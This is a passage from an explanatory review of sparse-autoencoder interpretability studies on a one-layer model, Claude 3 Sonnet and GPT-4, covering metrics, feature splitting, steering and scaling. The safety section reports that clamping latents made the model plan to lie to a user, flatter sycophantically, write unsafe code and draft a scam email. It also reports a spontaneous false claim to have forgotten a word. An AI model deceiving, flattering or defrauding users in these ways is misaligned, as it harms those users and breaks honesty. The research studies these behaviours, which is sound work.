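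In another test, Claude used the same labels to judge whether a latent promotes a given token. Half of the tokens were promoted and half were random, so guessing would give 50%. Claude averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons. However, Claude had seen the ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the labels, and the test used the next fifty, which are often of the same kind. The 74% therefore depends on how consistent a latent's outputs are as well as how well they match its inputs.

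The automated scores also depend heavily on the mix of test passages. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the passages to reflect how often each activation strength occurs in ordinary text, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and its label leads Claude to predict activity on all of these and on one in 1,000 of the others. In a million tokens, Claude would predict activity about 1,100 times and be right 100 times. The label could still accurately describe what the latent does when it fires, but it would be little help in finding those tokens in ordinary text.

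### Weak activations

Jermyn's ratings were lower for weak activations than for strong ones. Many latents fitted their interpretation across the whole activation range. Others fitted it across roughly the top 60% of the range and quickly became harder to interpret below that. Most activations are weak, so a latent can be easy to interpret when it matters most to the output but hard to interpret on most of the tokens where it fires.

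Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents may point at a slight angle to the feature they should represent. For example, an encoder row that should point along the Arabic direction might be tilted by 10 degrees towards an unrelated, perpendicular one. Arabic at strength 5 then gives a reading of 4.9, and the unrelated feature at strength 5 gives 0.9. Unless the latent's bias removes the smaller reading, the latent will fire weakly on text unrelated to Arabic, although its strongest examples will look purely Arabic.

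Top-k selection would remove some of these weak activations, but only on tokens where at least k other latents activate more strongly. It might keep them on tokens where few features are present.

### How much of the layer does the dictionary explain?

Loss recovered was 79% for the main dictionary. It increases with more latents or a weaker L1 penalty, and reached 94.5% for the group's largest dictionary, which had 131,072 latents.

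Bricken and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as the share of the layer that people understand. They expect a long tail of rare features, so each additional percentage point will probably require more latents than the last.

The baseline of zeros also inflates the result. In informal experiments, the group reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a smaller MLP. A high score therefore doesn't require thousands of features, since a few neurons trained for the purpose can perform much of the layer's function.

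In a February 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Templeton, Batson and Henighan write that most latents in the very wide autoencoders of the 2023 study fired extremely rarely and had no obvious interpretation. These latents took up most of the autoencoders' capacity, so the 94.5% may come from far fewer than 131,072 useful latents. Templeton and colleagues describe the problem as a barrier to training larger dictionaries.

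### From one base64 latent to many

With 512 latents, the dictionary has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. With 4,096 latents it has three for base64, and with 16,384 it has many more. As the dictionary grows, several more specific latents replace a general one, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting.

Of the three base64 latents, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Both promote nearly the same next tokens, but the digit latent promotes further digits much less. This difference reflects how the model divides text into tokens. Two digits in a row usually become a single token, so the token after a lone digit almost certainly doesn't start with a digit. The model predicts slightly better by treating letters and digits differently.

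The third latent followed no obvious rule. The group noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces written in base64, so they decoded the strings that activated each latent most. All the top examples for the third latent contained stretches of readable text encoded in base64, while none for the other two did. Nobody had thought to look for this distinction, so a probe, which needs a concept chosen in advance, would have missed it.

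Other latents split by subject. In the smallest dictionary, one latent responds to "the" in mathematical writing and promotes general continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder". In a larger dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the". Latents can also merge as the dictionary grows, so the splits do not form a simple tree.

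Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would find, and that many of these features form tight clusters with similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. A small dictionary would have room for only one latent per cluster, while a larger one would begin to separate the members. Choosing the right dictionary size would then matter less than it might seem, since a larger dictionary would add detail to the summary a smaller one gives. The conjecture also revises the account of superposition in the toy models, where features pushed each other apart until they were roughly evenly spaced.

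One of two alternatives the group considers is that some features are continuous families of directions, which they call feature manifolds, rather than single directions. Larger dictionaries would then keep splitting each family into smaller pieces, and no number of pieces would be correct.

The other possibility is that training the autoencoder creates some of the splits. Suppose the model represents "the" and physics by two perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. Two separate latents would incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent for "the" in physics, pointing along the sum of the two directions, would need a strength of √2 and incur a penalty of only 1.41λ. The L1 penalty therefore favours the combined latent even if the model keeps the two parts separate. Top-k training has a similar bias, as in the earlier example of the merged direction.

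Bricken and colleagues still think that the model itself uses some of these combinations. If it represented "the" and physics separately, their effects on its logits would add. Making "gauge" much more likely after "the" in a physics paper would then also make "gauge" more likely after "the" in a recipe, or after other words in the physics paper. A combined feature can avoid this by being active only where both conditions hold. This is a reason to expect combinations in the model, but the group did not test how many of the hundred latents for "the" have this origin.

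Splits can also be much less informative than the base64 ones. In their study of indirect object identification, Makelov and colleagues found that binary features broke up into many smaller latents that were harder to interpret, which they call over-splitting. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries simply show the same features in finer detail.

Latents can also form loops as the model writes, because the tokens one latent promotes can activate others. The base64 latent in the smallest dictionary promotes tokens that activate it again. Two other latents alternate to produce names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One fires on the capitals and predicts an underscore, and the other fires on the underscore and predicts capitals. In one of the larger dictionaries, a chain of very specific latents reproduces part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE",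 which appears in many software licences. The model seems to have memorised the phrase, despite having only 512 neurons.

### A copy of the model with shuffled weights

A dictionary might find interpretable latents simply because text has patterns. Even an untrained model's activations carry those patterns, since the same token always starts with the same vector. To test this explanation, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices and trained a dictionary on the resulting activations. Shuffling kept the weight values but destroyed the structure produced by training.

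Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, such as "file", "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable context, such as computer code, and the group could not find interpretations for them that made much sense. Jermyn rated latents from the real model higher. But in the automated test, where Claude predicts how strongly a latent fires from its label, the shuffled model's latents had the higher median score.

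Single-token latents explain most of this reversal. The shuffled model had more of them, and a label such as "the word 'file'" predicts their activations almost perfectly. Among the remaining latents, those from the real model scored higher, while the shuffled model's scored about as well as ordinary neurons. An average automated score can therefore be high even if the latents reflect nothing the model has learned. This weakens the main evidence of Cunningham's group, who compared latents with other directions in trained models but had no untrained model for comparison. Later studies ran similar controls on larger models.

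The test of promoted tokens separated the two models much better. Claude's accuracy fell to chance (50%) for the shuffled model. This was inevitable, because the shuffled output weights have no connection with the meaning of the tokens. This lack of connection also explains part of the gap in Jermyn's ratings, since a latent whose promoted tokens make no sense loses points even if its activations are clear.

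Bricken and colleagues use these effects as their main argument that the latents reflect how the model works. Training the autoencoder never uses the model's output, so patterns in the text alone can't explain why a latent that fires on Arabic also makes the model write Arabic.

The argument is sound, but many directions besides the right one could meet the same standard. Training has shaped this MLP's activations to predict the next token, so its average activation on Arabic text, minus its average on all text, would probably also promote Arabic characters. A direction that mixes several of the model's own Arabic features would too. In a one-layer model, nearly any direction that reliably picks out Arabic text should have roughly the right effect, whether or not the model uses it as a single feature.

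## Templeton and colleagues: features in Claude 3 Sonnet (2024)

The main doubt about the one-layer study was whether its method would work on a large model. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues, from the same team at Anthropic, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized commercial model at the time. They found latents for far more abstract properties than Arabic script, and clamping these latents changed the model's answers in ways that fitted the latents' labels. The paper gives less evidence about how typical such latents are and how much of the model the dictionaries capture. Anthropic published it on its own site in May 2024 and it reached arXiv in May 2026, so citations with the later date refer to the same experiments.

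### Three dictionaries for one layer

The researchers trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They chose the residual stream over an MLP because its vectors are shorter, so training takes less compute, and because it already combines any parts of a feature that come from different earlier layers.

The autoencoder uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, with one change from the 2023 version. Decoder vectors can have any length, and the penalty on each latent is its strength times the length of its decoder vector. Without the length factor, the autoencoder could halve the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

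| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A latent counts as dead here if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. If 35% is missing, the typical error is about 59% as long as the typical distance of a hidden state from the mean, so the latents leave out much of the hidden state even if people can interpret them.

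The compute needed for training is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. In smaller runs, the lowest loss the team could reach fell roughly as a power law with compute, and the best number of latents grew slightly faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to choose the number of steps for the largest dictionary. The loss was only a proxy for interpretability, although dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents.

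### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

One latent in the largest dictionary fires on mentions and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To measure its specificity, the team had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of its activations on a scale from 0 (the bridge is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the text is clearly about the bridge). The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on text about other San Francisco landmarks, or similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

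Bricken's Arabic latent showed the same decline in specificity, and some of the same explanations apply. Templeton and colleagues add that a latent might fire strongly on central cases of a feature and weakly on related ideas. If so, a weak response to Alcatraz would not be an error, but the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" would be slightly too narrow.

The latent also fires on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, even though the team removed any English in brackets. In each language it has the highest average activation of all the latents. Mentions of the bridge were too rare for Anthropic's later sensitivity test, so these few sentences are the best evidence that the latent fires reliably on its subject.

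The bridge latent also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the team trained the dictionary only on text. Some latents fired strongly on many images regardless of what they showed, so the team excluded those that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining latents, the bridge latent responded most strongly to a picture of the bridge.

Even so, it is only one of several latents that describe the bridge. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the next four most active latents respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in bridge names, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

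The team then clamped the bridge latent to ten times its highest value in the training data, at every token, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration based on this latent, was online for 24 hours that month. In a milder example, the team clamped a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model recommended walking across the bridge instead of just walking.

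### A latent for errors in code

Another latent, from the smallest dictionary, responds to mistakes in computer programs. The team first saw it fire on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python function that adds two numbers. It also fired on the same bug in C and Scheme, but not on "turn rihgt" in walking directions, so it does not detect typos in general.

The latent also responded to coding errors besides typos, including a division by zero, a request to repeat a word −1 times, and programs that add a string to an integer or assert that 1 equals 2. The team concluded that it represents a broad range of programming errors, but not necessarily all. They suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of error.

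Clamping the latent to three times its maximum on a correct program made the model produce a false error message, according to which Python cannot add one integer to another. Clamping the latent to minus five times its maximum on the faulty program made the model output 3, the result the program would have produced without the bug. When the team also added a prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, though this result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

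Clamping a latent to a negative value does more than ablating it, which sets it to zero. A ReLU latent is never negative, so the dictionary's normal reconstruction never subtracts that latent's direction. Ablation would have tested whether detecting the bug depends on the latent, while the negative clamp tests whether pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction makes the model treat faulty code as correct.

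A related latent fires on functions that add numbers, whether they do so directly or by calling another function. For example, it fires on the name "bar" if "bar" is defined to add two numbers, but not if it is defined to multiply them. When the team clamped the latent to five times its maximum activation on a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum.

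### Why an unrelated prompt is a better test

Examples of text that activates a latent don't show that the latent affects the output. Boosting the bridge latent on a text about San Francisco wouldn't show this either, because the model might have mentioned the bridge anyway.

If the prompt is unrelated to the bridge, the model's mentions of it can only come from the intervention. The team had named the latent from its inputs alone, so its effect on the output could have contradicted the name. The model does start writing about the bridge, so the later layers respond to this direction in a way that fits the name.

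This still doesn't show what the latent does in ordinary use, because the clamped values are far from ordinary. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to go outside the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a latent normally fires along with several related ones, as with the word "Bridge", so one latent alone has to be pushed much harder to have a comparable effect. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

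Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the model would not normally enter the clamped state. The experiment shows that the direction can make the model write about the bridge, but not how much the latent contributes at strength 1 when a tourist asks about San Francisco, or whether the later layers use it as a unit.

### How far the demonstrations generalise

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) later tested steering on the same model, using 29 latents related to social bias and politics. The model's accuracy on a general knowledge test changed little at steering factors between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. The bridge demonstration set its latent to ten times its maximum activation, so it was probably outside the range in which the model works normally.

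Within the range, changing a latent often affected more than its label described. Raising a latent for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased a gender bias score by 10%, but also an age bias score by 13%. A latent for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. One could not reliably predict all of a latent's effects from the text that activates it.

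In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, an outside group (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried to reproduce the main results on a public model, Llama 3.1 8B, with public dictionaries of 32,768 latents per layer. They found a latent in layer 18 that fires on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and fires more strongly the more closely a sentence relates to coffee. Amplifying it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

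Other latents gave less clear results. One in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin", because it responds to the token "coff". When this latent was steered negatively on a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Steering with a tennis latent changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer at one strength and to tennis at twice that strength. Ronge and colleagues used a single fixed random seed, so the soccer answer may be partly due to chance. The "coff" result is harder to dismiss, because the activations and the steering both point to the same mistake in the label.

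A latent's label can also match its effect at some steering strengths but not at others, so a test at a single strength can miss changes in the model's behavior. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent from a top-k autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B. The examples that activate it most strongly suggest that it represents an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strong steering in the latent's direction removed the disclaimers entirely. At half that strength, the model often adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

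The same experiments do support one part of the case for clamping, because the damage depended on which directions Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen changed and not only on the size of the change. When they suppressed three latents together, the model filled recipes and repair instructions with placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers. It did so in 6 of 2,400 answers when they instead changed random directions that distorted the hidden state by the same amount.

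*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 autoencoders and found almost no relation between how interpretable their latents were and how useful the autoencoders were for steering. The rank correlation was −0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.07.

### Latents against neurons

The bridge and code-error latents are selected examples. To look at more typical latents, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents from the smallest dictionary with 100 random neurons. The latents scored significantly higher on average for automated interpretability, using Claude 3 Opus, and also scored higher on the 0-to-3 rating of specificity. The team inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

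The latents might still have been copies of neurons, since every earlier MLP adds its output to the residual stream. To check, the team correlated a random subset of latents with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In a sample of these best matches, the neurons had almost nothing in common with the latents in meaning. This rules out single neurons as the source of most latents, but a latent could still reflect a small group of neurons acting together.

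Ronge and colleagues object that papers in this field show their most successful latents and leave the share of uninterpretable ones unclear. The random sample partly addresses this objection by showing that a typical latent is easier to describe than a typical neuron, but that is a weak standard. The comparison also lacks a control like Bricken's model with shuffled weights, whose latents got high automated scores.

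### Neighbours and splits

Latents whose decoder directions are close together tend to have related meanings. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is close to latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist regions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The neighbourhood of an immunology latent contains clusters for vaccines, particular diseases and, well apart from the rest, legal immunity.

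The dictionaries also show feature splitting. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also add features. Both have a group of earthquake latents close to the San Francisco ones, while no nearby latent in the smallest dictionary seems related to earthquakes.

### Which concepts get a latent

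Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. To look for a concept's latent, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had the model label them. A person then judged whether any label was specifically about the concept, so a general label such as "twentieth-century physicists" would not count.

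Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name occurs in text. The team tested between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually had none. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

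1 / (number of live latents)

For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. The cut-off was similar in all four categories.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may explain this result. The law describes many collections in which a few items are very common and most are rare, and it states that the frequency of the Nth most common item is proportional to 1/N. If a dictionary learned the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would therefore have a frequency proportional to 1/N, as the team observed.

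By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. If learning each concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion too. If the share of dead latents stayed the same, going from 12 million live latents to a billion would multiply both the latents and the data by about 83, and so the compute by about 7,000.

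The rule relies on counts of names, which measure a concept's frequency only roughly, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. The team trained the dictionaries on text much like the model's own training data, so they could not tell whether the rule depends on how often a concept appears in the model's training data or in the autoencoder's. Some latents counted as dead may just be rare. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

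Several latents can specify a concept together, so a reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Even if a larger dictionary gives a rare concept its own latent, that latent may fire unreliably, given the drop in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found.

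### Intermediate steps in a prediction

Latents could also show how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. The team gave Sonnet this unfinished text: 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. They looked for the latents that made the model favour "sad" over "happy". Ablating each active latent in turn gives a direct answer, but it takes one run of the model for every latent at every token. A cheaper estimate, called attribution, is

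attributionᵢ = zᵢ (g · dᵢ)

where zᵢ is the latent's strength, dᵢ its decoder direction, and g the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to the hidden state. Ablation shifts the hidden state by −zᵢdᵢ, so this formula gives the resulting loss for "sad" if the rest of the model were linear.

Two latents had the largest effect by either measure. One represents a wish to be alone and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other represents sadness and was active on "John feels", although the prompt mentions no sadness, so the layers before the middle of the model had already partly inferred John's mood. The most active latents, excluding those for the start of the text, included less informative ones, such as one for "be" in phrases like "want to be".

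A second prompt, "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", takes more steps to complete. The answer is Sacramento, and the five latents with the largest effect on it represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Most of them rank far lower by activation. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent the 97th. Over the two prompts together, ablation effects had a correlation of 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation.

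The team also checked that these latents were not simply responding to basketball. When they asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

The ablations show that each latent affects the answer, so Ronge and colleagues understate the evidence when they argue that the example demonstrates only that the latents are active. But they are right that it doesn't show the latents interacting. All five latents belong to the same layer, so none can have caused another, and the experiment cannot show that the model went from Bryant to the Lakers and then to California. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. They report that on some other prompts, the latents with the largest effects mostly represented the input or the upcoming output,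 and they suspect that the intermediate steps in those cases happen in other layers.

### Latents relevant to safety

The team searched for latents connected with ways in which a language model might do harm, and found many. They include latents for security flaws in code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, scam emails, biological weapons, and people who hide their strength until the right moment. Several changed the model's behaviour in the expected way when clamped:

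| Latent | Multiple of its maximum | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | Writes a program that reserves one byte too few for a string |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Lavishly praises a user who claims to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 | Writes out a plan to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Writes a request for $1,000,000 that it would normally refuse to write |

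Clamping could also make an answer more accurate. When a user asked the model to forget a word, it normally replied that it had. This was false, because the word was still in the text the model was processing. A latent for internal conflict was active just before this answer. Clamping that latent to twice its maximum made the model give the word and reply that it could not forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

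Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of these latents. Knowing what lies are, being able to lie, and lying are different things. The model's training text contains many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so we would expect the model to represent these concepts. A latent for deception should fire on the text of a spy novel, for example. A researcher's intervention produced the harmful outputs in the table, so they are not evidence that the model would produce them on its own.

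The same caution applies to latents that fire when a user asks the model about itself. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated latents for ghosts and souls, for artificial intelligence that escapes human control, and for people who say "I'm fine" insincerely. A similar question about the weather did not activate them. These latents may have ordinary uses. For example, the model might use a latent for dangerous AI to explain that it is harmless, or one for emotions to say that it has none.

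The team describes the latents as plausibly useful for safety but says the work does not show that any of them actually are. They consider it more informative to ask when the latents fire, for example whether particular ones must be active before the model gives dangerous advice. They compared steering with simpler methods only informally, on seven examples.

### The limitations the paper lists

The team considers some limitations superficial. For instance, the dictionaries' training data included no images and none of the dialogues Anthropic had used to fine-tune the model. More varied data would fix this, and the dictionaries still worked on images, which suggests that the omission may not matter very much.

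A deeper problem is that nobody knows the correct set of features to compare a dictionary against. The goal is interpretability, which the training loss does not measure, and the team had no principled way to decide how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser code. Showing that the loss falls with more compute therefore doesn't establish that the dictionaries become more interpretable.

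Features may also be spread over several layers, which the team calls cross-layer superposition. Little in training pushes a language model to keep each feature within one layer. The residual stream at the middle layer includes what earlier layers have contributed, but if later layers supply the rest of a feature, a dictionary trained on the middle layer cannot capture it properly.

The team thinks they probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than a complete set would contain, even for the one layer they studied. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the language model. They suggest autoencoders that need less compute, or ones that can learn rare features from less data. Even a complete dictionary would be too large for people to inspect, so the team expects to need automated labelling or some larger structure among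 the latents.

Finding the features would still not explain the computation. Attention blocks may store features in superposition across their heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. Because features overlap, the weights between them may include many connections that are only side effects of the overlap, which would make it hard to trace how one feature leads to another. The team considers the underlying theory useful but not well tested, and finds it quite plausible that some features occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction.

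The last problem is shrinkage, which Templeton and colleagues believe significantly harms their autoencoders regardless of size or training time. Top-k selection avoids it but does not address the other limitations. The team had tried to reduce shrinkage with a penalty that levels off for strong activations. This improved the usual metrics but made the latents less interpretable, and the team could not explain why.

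## Gao and colleagues: top-k autoencoders on GPT-4 (2024)

A few weeks after Templeton and colleagues' study, Gao and colleagues reported on top-k autoencoders for GPT-4. They worked out how reconstruction error depends on the number of latents and on k, and evaluated the latents in several ways that do not rely on that error.

Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder has 16 million latents. They trained it on hidden states from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens from texts only 64 tokens long. Only 7% of the latents were dead at the end of training, which left roughly 15 million live, compared with 12 million in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

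### How the error falls with size

For autoencoders on GPT-4 with n latents, the team fitted this formula:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the normalised error, which equals one minus the explained variance. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on k, so it is a floor that no number of latents can lower. At k = 32 the formula simplifies to about 1.49 · n^−0.163 + 0.20:

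| Latents | Part that falls with size | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2²⁰) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16.8 million (2²⁴) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1.07 billion (2³⁰) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Halving the first part takes about 70 times as many latents. Raising k is more effective. With 1 million latents and k = 128, the formula gives an error of 0.28, lower than with 16.8 million latents at k = 32. But raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the floor only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18.

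The bottom two rows are extrapolations. The team fitted the formula to autoencoders trained until the error stopped falling, but ran out of compute before the 16-million-latent run reached that point. The formula also holds only while k is far below the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

Even a real drop in error may come partly from a larger dictionary letting the code carry more information. Each active latent is a choice of one out of n, so going from 2²⁰ to 2²⁴ latents lets the code carry four more bits per active latent, or 128 more bits per token at k = 32. The infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 mentioned earlier is the extreme case. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare error between dictionaries of different sizes.

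### One reconstruction, two grades

When the team replaced GPT-4's hidden states at this layer with the largest autoencoder's reconstructions, loss recovered was 98.2%. The resulting loss matched that of a language model trained from scratch with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Both measures describe the same increase in loss. As an invented example, suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 and zeroing the residual stream raises it to 12. An autoencoder that recovers 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is small compared with the 10 points added by zeroing, but a language model's loss falls so slowly with compute that reducing it by 0.18 can take ten times as much training compute.

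Loss-recovered figures from different places in a model are not comparable, because they are measured against zeroing the activations, which does more harm in some places than in others. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported was for an MLP, where zeroing leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. A residual-stream autoencoder with 98% could easily damage its model more. Two autoencoders at the same place should be compared by their shortfall from 100%, since going from 98% to 99% halves the damage.

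The compute grade is harder to produce because it requires a series of comparable models whose training compute is known. It also measures only how well the model predicts on average when a single layer is replaced. When several layers are replaced at once, even ranking autoencoders by explained variance can fail to show which ones best preserve the model's predictions. *ReSAE* (2026) trains autoencoders on what remains of a layer's hidden states after subtracting a linear prediction from earlier layers. On Pythia-1.4B, these autoencoders had lower explained variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better.

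Massive activations can also inflate explained variance. In many models, a few dimensions take enormous values on a few tokens, so most of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k autoencoders with k = 64 on ten models and measured the error with and without that direction. If the direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported fraction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor was about 890. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained.

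Gao and colleagues scaled every hidden state to the same length before training, so very large states got no extra weight. Their error of around 0.30 is probably a more accurate measure of reconstruction quality than Qwen's 0.0004, even though it is much higher.

### Grading the latents

The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks to check whether the dictionaries contain expected concepts, such as the sentiment of a review, the language of a text and a person's occupation. For each task, they fitted a separate probe to each latent and kept the best result. Top-k latents did better than ReLU latents on GPT-2, and latents did better than single coordinates of the residual stream on both GPT-2 and GPT-4. For GPT-4, the coordinates had an average loss of 0.600, compared with 0.693 for guessing on an evenly balanced task, so single coordinates carry little usable information about these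 concepts.

There are two reasons to discount the probe scores somewhat. Only the best latent counts, which gives a dictionary of 16 million latents an advantage over the residual stream, with its far fewer coordinates. The probes also use each latent's value before top-k selection, so a latent can score well on a concept without being in the top k when the concept is present. Anthropic found this failure in its sensitivity tests on Claude.

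For the second measure, the team described latents by simple token patterns, using an improved version of a program called Neuron to Graph. The program takes a passage on which a latent fires, cuts it to the shortest ending that still activates the latent at least half as strongly, and replaces tokens that make no difference with wildcards. Precision is how often the latent fires where the pattern matches, and recall is how often the pattern matches where the latent fires. Both measure how well the pattern predicts the latent, so the pattern's precision corresponds to the latent's sensitivity as defined earlier, and its recall to the latent's specificity.

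High recall alone can be misleading. Bills and colleagues found a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Their method gives the explanation "stop" a high score, although it also matches every other use of the word. On GPT-2, patterns for top-k latents had over 1.5 times the recall of patterns for ReLU latents, with a loss of less than 10% in precision. This suggests that top-k selection removes many of the weak, unrelated activations that Bricken's group saw.

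Bricken and colleagues had proposed a strict test of explanations but thought it would take a lot of resources. The team used these patterns to run a version that takes fewer. They replaced each latent's actual strength with the strength its pattern predicts, decoded the result and ran the rest of GPT-2 on it. The model predicted text better than it would if only its use of adjacent token pairs could be explained. That baseline is easy to beat, but the test measures only what the explanations capture.

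The third measure is how widely the effects of ablating a latent spread. The team recorded the change in every possible next token's logit at the current position and later ones, over 16 positions in all, and subtracted the median change at each position. For the resulting list of N changes, they calculated

(sum of absolute changes)² / (N × sum of squared changes)

This measure equals m/N if a latent changes m of the N logits equally and leaves the others unchanged. Latents scored 10 to 14%, compared with about 60% for single coordinates and an expected 64% or so for a list of random numbers. A latent's effects are therefore far more concentrated than a coordinate's. But 10% of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens is still about 5,000, too many to list in a label.

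More latents generally improved all of these measures. The effect of k was mixed:

| Measure on GPT-2 | Effect of raising k |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Falls |
| Probe scores | Improve, then get worse |
| Token-pattern explanations | Get worse |
| Spread of ablation effects | Narrows, then widens at k = 512 |

The reversals happen as k nears GPT-2's 768 dimensions. At that point, an autoencoder can do well by learning the k directions with the most variance and using them on nearly every token, much like principal component analysis. Below that range, a k chosen for accurate reconstruction or good probe scores gives latents that are harder to describe.

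Most latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries seemed interpretable to Gao and colleagues, even on randomly chosen activations. The GPT-4 latents were less consistently interpretable. Some fired on the same concept in several languages, or on technical ideas such as algebraic rings, but the team acknowledges that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They hope that better methods, more latents and longer training will fix this. Their clamping experiment, in which suppressing a profanity latent reduced swearing, used GPT-2. The GPT-4 run is therefore strong evidence that top-k training works at this scale, but weaker evidence that it makes the model understandable.

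### What the reconstruction leaves out

The formula's error floor surprised the team, since an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct any state. They suspect that hidden states contain parts with varying amounts of structure, the least structured of which resemble random noise, which a sparse code reconstructs poorly. When they trained top-k autoencoders on pure 768-dimensional noise, doubling the dictionary reduced the error by only about 3%. On GPT-2's hidden states, the fitted exponent implies a reduction of about 16%.

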